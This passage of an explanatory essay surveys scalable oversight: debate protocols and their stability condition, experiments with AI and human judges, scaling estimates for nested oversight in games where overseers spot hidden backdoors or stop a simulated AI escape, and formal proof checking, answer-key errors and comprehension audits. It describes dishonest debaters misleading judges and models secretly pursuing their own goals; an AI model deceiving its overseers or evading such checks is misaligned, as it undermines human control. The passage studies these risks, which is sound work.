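Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this on average against any dishonest Alice, with computing power comparable to hers. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only under two conditions. She must be able to answer every subclaim correctly herself, and her argument must be *stable*, so that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. More exactly, an argument has stability $\rho$ if

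$$P(\text{conclusion wrong}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. The bound has to hold however the errors are correlated, and a lower $\rho$ means a more stable argument.

In one of their examples, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies find this. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to change the majority, so $\rho$ is 4. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 20% chance of being wrong. An argument with 100 subclaims that must all be true has a $\rho$ of 100, so a 1% chance of error in each subclaim could leave no confidence in the conclusion.

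If Alice can't find a stable argument for a true claim, she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, so rejecting both is safer. In practice, Alice can also make only a limited number of subclaims in each round, because Bob has to consider every combination of true and false answers, and twenty subclaims have about a million combinations. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

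### When a critic helps an AI judge

These theorems don't show how well today's models would do as debaters or judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. The debater model played two roles. As the proposer, it solved a problem and argued for its solution. As the critic, it said whether it agreed with the solution and why. The judge then decided whether the solution was right. In the consultancy condition, the proposer argued without a critic.

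The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles, all with known answers. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution. In many earlier experiments, the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate may have helped mainly by supplying missing facts. Debate had worked less well when nothing was hidden from the judge.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by *macro-F1*, because a judge that approves everything can have high accuracy when most solutions are right. For the verdict "right", the F1 score is

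$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{2a+b+c}$$

where $a$ is the number of right solutions the judge approves, $b$ the number of wrong ones it approves, and $c$ the number of right ones it rejects. The F1 for the verdict "wrong" works the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 70 of 100 solutions are right and the judge approves all of them, its accuracy is 70%. But its F1 scores are 0.82 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

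The table shows how much higher macro-F1 was with debate than with consultancy. The last two columns, based on a review of transcripts, give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution itself.

| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
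| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped the first three judges and made no significant difference to the last two. The gain depends on how the judge's instructions are worded. With simpler instructions, it fell to 7.3 points for the first pair because the judge did better in consultancy.

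The critics helped mainly by exposing wrong solutions. In the three pairs that benefited, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected right solutions about as often as before. Approving a wrong solution is the more harmful mistake when developers use the verdicts as training rewards. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight by itself, but a judge doesn't have to solve a puzzle to see that a proposed rule fails on one of the examples. A good critic can therefore help a judge exceed the limit that Chen and colleagues derived for judges that must find the answer themselves.

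According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps when two conditions are both met. The critic has to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution, and the judge has to check the critic's objections instead of just repeating them. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own once a critic was involved. Because both conditions failed in both pairs, the experiment can't show whether meeting just one would be enough. It covered only five pairs, so the claim that debate helps when both are met is also still a hypothesis.

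All the debater models were better at checking solutions than at finding them, including in the pairs where debate made no difference, so this gap doesn't explain why debate made a difference only in some pairs. A critic that is good at checking therefore doesn't help a judge that checks equally well.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Judges that saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those that saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. A developer could save money by asking for one critique and skipping the rebuttals, although rebuttals might still be useful in training. On the programming tasks, adding a second consultant to argue for the solution did not make up for the lack of a critic.

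The judges that benefited ended up within about 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1, so a developer who just took the critic's verdict would have done about as well. A judge might be more useful as protection against a critic that lies, but this experiment didn't test that, because the critic was free to agree or disagree.

### People judging debates

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about science and technology. In one debate, one side argued that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other argued that it had only funded research and then lost interest. Participants in the debate group chose between two such statements, read three short rounds of argument, and chose again. People in the consultancy group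 questioned a single AI consultant instead of reading a debate.

The experiment included 507 people in five groups. Two of the groups discussed the debate, either with other people or with two AI models, but only after giving a second answer. The table shows the four groups that answered the same question twice.

| Group | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
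|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |
| Debate, later discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, later discussion with AI | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |

The rise in the first group was statistically significant (p = 0.028), and random guessing doesn't explain it well. Of the people who started out wrong, 35% switched, compared with 11% of those who started out right. If people had just guessed again, these rates would have been the same.

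The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate, because this group happened to start well below 50%. The other two debate groups gained less, and neither gain was significant by itself. Across all three groups, the accuracy of the 324 people who read a debate rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, so a gain of about ten points is more realistic. About four in ten people still chose the false statement, even though the AI arguing for the true one presumably knew the facts.

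The comparison with consultancy is less informative than it looks because the researchers told the consultant which statement to defend, and had it defend the true and the false one in separate sessions. If the sessions were split evenly, people who always believed the consultant would have been right half the time, close to the consultancy group's 48.8% accuracy. Elasky's consultancy was a fairer comparison because the proposer defended its own solution. Carro's consultancy group does show that confidence can be misleading. After talking to the consultant, people's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, although they were no more accurate.

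Confidence was a better sign of accuracy after a debate. Carro and colleagues found that people who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, though only 28% of the judgments were that confident. Discussion with other people afterward raised confidence further but left accuracy almost unchanged, at 62.2%. Combining separate judgments looked more promising. When the researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took a majority vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it.

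Carro and colleagues' data don't establish their additional claim that the benefit carries over to related topics. In a fifth group, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same general topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. After correction for multiple tests, the p-value was 1.0. The researchers point out that this group did about as well as the group that answered the debated question. But the margin of error on that comparison is roughly 14 percentage points either way, so the study could easily have missed a large loss of accuracy.

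The results for AI judges were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading debates, a statistically significant gain. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not quite significant, and three other commercial models barely changed. Gemma-3-4B, a small downloadable model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these judges already knew many of the answers, so they had less to learn from debate than people did. When the researchers instructed the commercial models to hold particular beliefs, half true and half false, debate significantly helped two of the five.

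### How oversight changes as the gap grows

Neither of these experiments varied the gap in ability between judge and debater in a controlled way. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the effect of this gap by having many pairs of models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. They used the results to give every model an Elo rating in each role, then fitted lines relating these ratings to the models' general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena votes.

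The table gives their estimates of how often oversight would succeed if the opponent's general rating were 400 points higher than the overseer's.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after reading two AI debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work with other players to identify a secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
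| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7% is barely above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin, so the debate gives the judge hardly any useful help at this gap. The other games have far lower success rates, but random play almost never succeeds in them. As the gap widens further, the estimates generally fall, and the one for debate approaches 50%.

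These estimates are for *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, and Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best overall chance. Extra steps help only if the overseer has an advantage in the game. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, and ratings in the game rise point for point with general ability. Against an opponent 400 points more capable, it wins half the time. Adding a model halfway between them to do the second check gives each overseer a 200-point lead and a 76% chance of winning, so both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps, all succeed 52% of the time. If neither side has an advantage, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%.

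The games also differed in how much each side gained from being more capable. On three of four sets of debate questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more than it helped the overseer. But stronger attackers succeeded more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because the backdoors were better hidden.

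The percentages are rough guides at best. The models were playing roles, and an AI that can describe an escape in a story may be unable to carry one out. Chatbot Arena votes are an imperfect measure of ability. The calculation also extends straight lines fitted to the data and assumes each step is independent, although a mistake in one check could easily affect the next.

### Parts that are still hard to judge

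Debate works best when the two sides can narrow their disagreement to something the judge can settle. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, doubt that debaters can always do this for research. They consider a plan to have AI agents do the research needed to make the next generation of AI safe. Someone would have to combine the findings into an estimate of the probability that the new model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Unlike a programming task, this judgment has no agreed test of correctness, and people may get it wrong in systematic ways.

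Splitting the judgment into parts may leave some parts that are also hard. For example, the judge might have to decide how much an experiment on a different model, built to misbehave, reveals about the new one. Experts could disagree about that even if they agreed on every fact about the experiment. A debate that narrowed to this question could not divide the problem any further, and the judge still could not settle it reliably.

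Bowkis and colleagues themselves give the best reply, which is that splitting a question is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole. How much easier the parts must be depends on the method. Suppose a judge is right about the whole question 60% of the time. If she splits it into three parts and judges each one correctly 80% of the time, she gets all three right only 51% of the time, so she would have done better not to split it. In a debate, though, she rules only on the disputed part. If the critic picks out the part that is wrong, her chance of a correct verdict is 80%. If nothing is wrong, the critic will attack the part she is most likely to misjudge, so her accuracy on the hardest part determines the result. This reply therefore depends on the critic being able to find the flaw, which an obfuscated argument prevents.

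Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how to combine results from the separate parts of a problem. Suppose ten studies each indicate that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If the studies all depend on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be 10%. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods, including debate, don't handle correlated errors well enough.

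Prover–estimator debate partly answers this, because its stability condition has to hold however the errors are correlated. If the model is safe as long as at least one of the ten studies is right, the argument has a $\rho$ of 1, and the condition allows for a 10% chance of error. This avoids false confidence, but a hundred more studies of the same quality wouldn't lower the figure, even if they were independent. To justify more confidence, someone would have to show that the studies don't share a weakness, which is another hard judgment.

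Researchers don't yet know how often research judgments can be split into parts that are easy enough for a weaker judge. Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring this with questions that only specialists can currently answer, and with finished research projects too recent to be in the AI's training data.

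## AI proofs that people can check but could not find

A debate can narrow to a question that the judge still can't settle, but in mathematics, anyone who knows the rules can check each step of a fully written-out proof, however clever its author was. A person can find the factors of 8,051 by trying to divide it by each prime in turn, starting from 2, but none works until the 23rd prime, 83. Someone who is told that 8,051 = 83 × 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. For the product of two four-digit primes, the search can take more than a thousand divisions, but the check is still one multiplication.

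A judge can therefore approve an answer she could never have found, so Chen and colleagues exempt such tasks from their limit on judges.

### Testing an answer with random questions

A judge can test the results of some long calculations without redoing them. Suppose an AI multiplies two matrices (square tables of numbers), $A$ and $B$, each with 10,000 rows and columns, and reports the result as $C$. Redoing the calculation by the schoolbook method takes a trillion multiplications. *Freivalds' test*, named after the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, takes about 300 million. The judge picks a random list $r$ of 10,000 zeros and ones, multiplies $B$ by $r$, multiplies $A$ by that product, and compares the outcome with $C$ times $r$.

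If $C$ is right, the two sides always match. A small example shows what happens when it is wrong. The correct product here is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the AI reports 51 instead of 50. If the judge happens to pick $r = (0,1)$, the left side is $(22, 50)$ and the right side is $(22, 51)$, so she catches the error. If she picks $(1,0)$, both sides are $(19, 43)$ and she misses it. She would catch the error with two of the four possible lists.

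A wrong product of any size fails each round with probability at least 1/2. Let $D = AB - C$, and suppose its entry $d_{ij}$ is not zero. This entry contributes $d_{ij}r_j$ to row $i$ of $Dr$. Whatever the rest of the row adds up to, at most one of the two possible values of $r_j$ can make the total zero and hide the error. The chance that a wrong product passes 20 rounds with fresh random lists is therefore at most $1/2^{20}$, or less than one in a million. All 20 rounds together take the judge less than 1% of the work of multiplying the matrices.

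She doesn't need to trust the AI or know how it works, but she has to pick her lists after it has committed to $C$. An AI that could predict she would use (1,0) could hide its mistakes in the second column.

In an *interactive proof*, the weaker party, or *verifier*, can also question the stronger one, or *prover*. Shafi Goldwasser and other computer scientists introduced the idea in the 1980s. In a standard example, a colorblind verifier holds two balls that look identical to him. His friend, the prover, says one is red and the other green. The verifier puts the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again, and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls really were identical, his friend could only guess, and would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row.

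The verifier now has excellent evidence that his friend can tell the balls apart, and therefore that they differ. But he doesn't know which one is red, or even that they differ in color, since his friend might be telling them apart by a scratch.

Interactive proofs can also settle much harder questions. In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir proved that a weak verifier can settle any problem in PSPACE by questioning only one prover. Debates between perfect players can settle the same class of problems.

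### A person questioning a language model

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) replaces the infallible computer verifier in these classical results with a person who sometimes makes mistakes. The person questions a language model about a fixed claim, and each check the claim passes counts as evidence for it. She accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold she set in advance, and rejects it if any check fails or she runs out of rounds.

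A checker's own mistakes limit how many checks she should make. Suppose each check exposes a false claim half the time, as in Freivalds' test, and she carries out each one correctly 99% of the time. With five checks, she accepts a false claim about 3% of the time and a true one about 95% of the time. With twenty, she almost never accepts a false claim, but she accepts a true one only about 82% of the time, because a single mistake makes her reject it.

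The method works only if each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim, no matter how the model answers. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organizer who checks a conference schedule for conflicts by picking requirements at random. If the schedule breaks one requirement out of 50, each random check has a 2% chance of finding the problem. She would need 149 checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, so she would do better to go through all 50 requirements. Freivalds' test is much more efficient because each comparison mixes about half the entries of $C$, so a single wrong entry affects half of all possible comparisons.

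Most questions people ask a language model have no test like that. A user can ask the model to clarify its argument, but Zhang and colleagues don't count the replies as evidence, because a model defending a false claim could give the same ones. They also ran simulations in which a second model played the verifier. Answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. No people took part, so the simulations don't show how reliably a person would do the checks.

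### What a proof checker guarantees

A *proof checker* is a program that verifies mathematical proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, a widely used one, an author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. A reader who trusts the kernel can therefore accept the proof without having to trust its author.

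Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much checking Lean can save mathematicians. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. In August 2026, a team of agents running Anthropic's Claude wrote a Lean proof in eleven days. Anthropic reports that people sometimes commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. The proof came with 13 million lines of code, but a mathematician can read just the one-line statement and leave Lean to check the rest.

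Even running the check can require a powerful computer. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recounts that his computer ran out of memory when he tried to check Anthropic's code. He refused to vouch for it until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Lean has also had a bug that could have let it accept a false proof.

Buzzard is more concerned about the one line that people do have to read. His example looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it applies to Lean's "natural numbers", which include zero. The statement is false because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean accepts it as well-formed but would reject any attempt to prove it.

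So that mistake would soon be noticed. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. If an author accidentally required that $a > b$, $b > c$ and $c > a$, no numbers would meet the conditions, and Lean would accept a proof of any conclusion about them. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this *specification risk* and say that people remain responsible for it.

Reading the statement of a theorem can be a large job. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of every finite group, an algebraic structure that often describes symmetries. The original proof took about a hundred mathematicians several decades and fills thousands of journal pages. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe a complete formal version by the company Axiom and report that the work exposed a problem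 in a published argument. But the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the crucial ones.

He thinks Axiom's proof of the theorem is the best evidence that the definitions are right. The proof is reasonable evidence against many possible mistakes. If the definition of one rare group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the claim that the list is complete would be false and impossible to prove. The proof is weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad, because a list with extra groups would still include all the right ones and the theorem would still have a proof.

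Sometimes the theorem proved in Lean isn't the paper's main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Of the 290 that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 whose code doesn't even state the main theorem. One is presented as a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code proved the conjecture.

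### The proofs of autumn 2026

凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report, recounts a 1956 letter from the logician Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann. Gödel wrote that if a machine could find a proof of length $n$ in about $n$ or $n^2$ steps, mathematicians could leave yes-or-no questions entirely to it. Computer scientists still don't know whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. This more general question is called the *P versus NP* problem.

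In November 2026, AI systems settled an algebraic version of it, called VP versus VNP. The question concerns two quantities that anyone can calculate for a small square table of numbers. For a table with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the *determinant* is $ad - bc$ and the *permanent* is $ad + bc$. Larger tables follow the same pattern, with one product for every way of choosing one number from each row and each column. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, calculates both for the table with rows (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), getting a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450.

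A table with 20 rows involves about 2.4 quintillion products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that finds its determinant in a few thousand steps, but nobody had found a similar shortcut for the permanent. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no such shortcut exists using only addition and multiplication. If he was right, the number of steps must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

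On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, and OpenAI released another less than four hours later. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long, lists only Claude as its author, and comes with 73,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI's version has about 440,000 lines. No mathematician had worked through either proof in full when it came out, and nobody needed to do so to know that each step was valid. It also helps that the companies formalized the problem separately, because a mistake in one set of definitions might not appear in the other. But AI models tend to make the same mistakes, so people still need to read the definitions.

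People also have to judge what a result is good for. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains that the theorem doesn't settle P versus NP, because an ordinary computer can manipulate the digits of a number in ways that addition and multiplication can't. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, cites the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur, who considers the advance far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before. He thinks its methods are powerful tools for studying the difficulty of problems, but that more research is needed to find out how widely they apply. Lean can't help with that assessment, because it checks whether a proof is valid regardless of how important the theorem is.

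### Five experts and one theorem

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, but nobody had shown that the quantum version makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. OpenAI produced a proof that it does, and a committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, reviewed it. The committee said early on that it was checking whether the formal definitions matched those that physicists and mathematicians normally use. A later statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), explains that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, so the hard question is whether "the theorem proved is the one announced".

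The formal theorem that OpenAI offered was a little too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. A theorem could be too weak in this way if it listed only the general requirements for a quantum theory, since a theory of particles that never affect one another also meets many of them. The committee wrote stronger tests of its own, and the submission passed them.

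None of the five had to find the proof, but they needed a deep understanding of the subject to notice that the theorem was too weak and to work out what was missing. A proof checker therefore leaves people with a much smaller question to judge, but one that a non-expert, such as the patient choosing a surgeon, could not answer.

The committee also found that the proof doesn't properly credit the earlier work its construction relies on. Lean cannot detect this, because a step's validity doesn't depend on who thought of it first. An earlier AI proof, of the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, had raised similar questions. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that the paper on that proof names OpenAI as its author, although it acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced the result together.

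The committee kept the proof to itself while it worked. Lausson (2026) reports in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* that this frustrated mathematicians for weeks. Douglas and colleagues argue that the problems they found justify a short, fixed delay, so that a result can appear with an account of what it establishes. But they accept that the group doing the checking shouldn't set that policy. On November 25 they released everything they still held, labeled as unassessed.

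### When the answer key is wrong

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. In theoretical physics, an expert who wants to test an AI usually works out the answer herself and compares. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems, with answers, from specialists in many areas. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The answers are numerical, so that an AI cannot guess them and nobody has to decide whether two formulas are equivalent.

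The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 of the 50 right when it could search the web and write programs, for an average of under $3 per problem. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 got 46, and three other systems got between 21 and 34. Each system had only one attempt, so the gap between the top two could be luck. No system solved the one problem that Astra missed. Its intended solution depends partly on a play on the question's wording.

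The researchers initially marked several of Astra's other answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. Astra's answers matched the corrected solutions in every case.

Mistakes in an answer key matter more as the systems being tested improve, just as an AI judge's own mistakes do. Suppose the key is wrong on a fraction $e$ of questions, a model is right on a fraction $s$, and their mistakes are independent and never coincide. The model's measured score is $s(1-e)$, so even a perfect model can't score above $1-e$. Of the answers that the key marks wrong, the share that are really right is

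$$\frac{se}{1-s(1-e)}$$

If an answer key is wrong on 10% of questions and its errors are independent of the model's, a model that is right 60% of the time will be right in about 13% of its disagreements with the key. For a model that is right 98% of the time, the figure is 83%. So an expert can usually assume that a weak model is wrong when it disagrees with her key, but she should recheck her own work when a very strong one does. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports "broken evaluations" after experts regraded leading tests, which suggests that the problem affects more than one benchmark.

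Rechecking only the disputed answers can raise a model's score but never lower it, because nobody looks again when a wrong answer matches a wrong key. Long numerical answers would rarely match by coincidence, but a wrong answer could match the key if the model and the expert made the same mistake. Chandra and colleagues mention that some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely. An expert could guard against this by redoing a random sample of the answers on which she and the model agree.

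The experts could correct their keys because they could retrace the calculation once they knew something was wrong. Retracing it will be harder for problems that take a person a year instead of a day. An answer key also can't show whether a problem was worth solving. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, AI agents asked to propose new problems focus too much on details that physicists find uninteresting, and they are not good at switching to a more promising question when the first proves too hard.

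### Knowing that a result is right without understanding it

The colorblind verifier knows that the balls differ but can't see how. Similarly, a mathematician who trusts Lean can know that a theorem is true without having any idea why. People can now publish theorems they don't understand.

The organizers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed their rules for 2027 because of AI tools. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that these tools let people produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. Such authors probably couldn't answer questions about their result or explain what to try next. The organizers were also worried about the number of submissions, which was about 800 at each of the two previous conferences and 1,665 on the public list for 2027.

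Authors and reviewers may use AI, but submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each author can appear on at most five. For every paper, an author must also appear on screen in a video explaining it, usually 20 to 30 minutes long, though authors can use AI to prepare the slides. The organizers say they mainly assess the paper, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. A correct and important proof could therefore be rejected because none of its authors can explain it.

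A recorded talk is limited evidence of understanding, because an author could rehearse an AI-written script. Goldman warned that a smooth performance is weak evidence of expertise. Reviewers would learn more by asking questions the author hadn't prepared for.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes questioning of this kind for companies that develop AI, where people increasingly approve work they haven't followed. The proposal reports that by August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, meaning it did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised. It also quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

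In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. The team responsible for it then has to explain it without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. Each key part has to be understood by someone on the team, but nobody has to know everything. If the team fails, it stops developing that work and anything that depends on it until it fixes the problem. After repeated failures, the company would have to suspend the unit's right to release products and withdraw the affected releases.

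The auditors would examine only a sample, which is enough to detect a widespread problem. If teams didn't understand a quarter of their work, ten randomly chosen audits would have about a 94% chance of finding at least one failure. But the auditors would probably miss a single dangerous change that nobody understood.

Understanding matters more here than in pure mathematics, because no proof checker can confirm that a change to a model's training is safe. But the auditors need enough expertise to tell a good explanation from a merely fluent one, which is a version of the problem Goldman's novice faced. They also can't demand more than the field knows. The proposal requires a thorough understanding of a system's design and of what its code does, but not an explanation of the root causes of a model's behavior, so a team could pass by explaining exactly how it trained the model.
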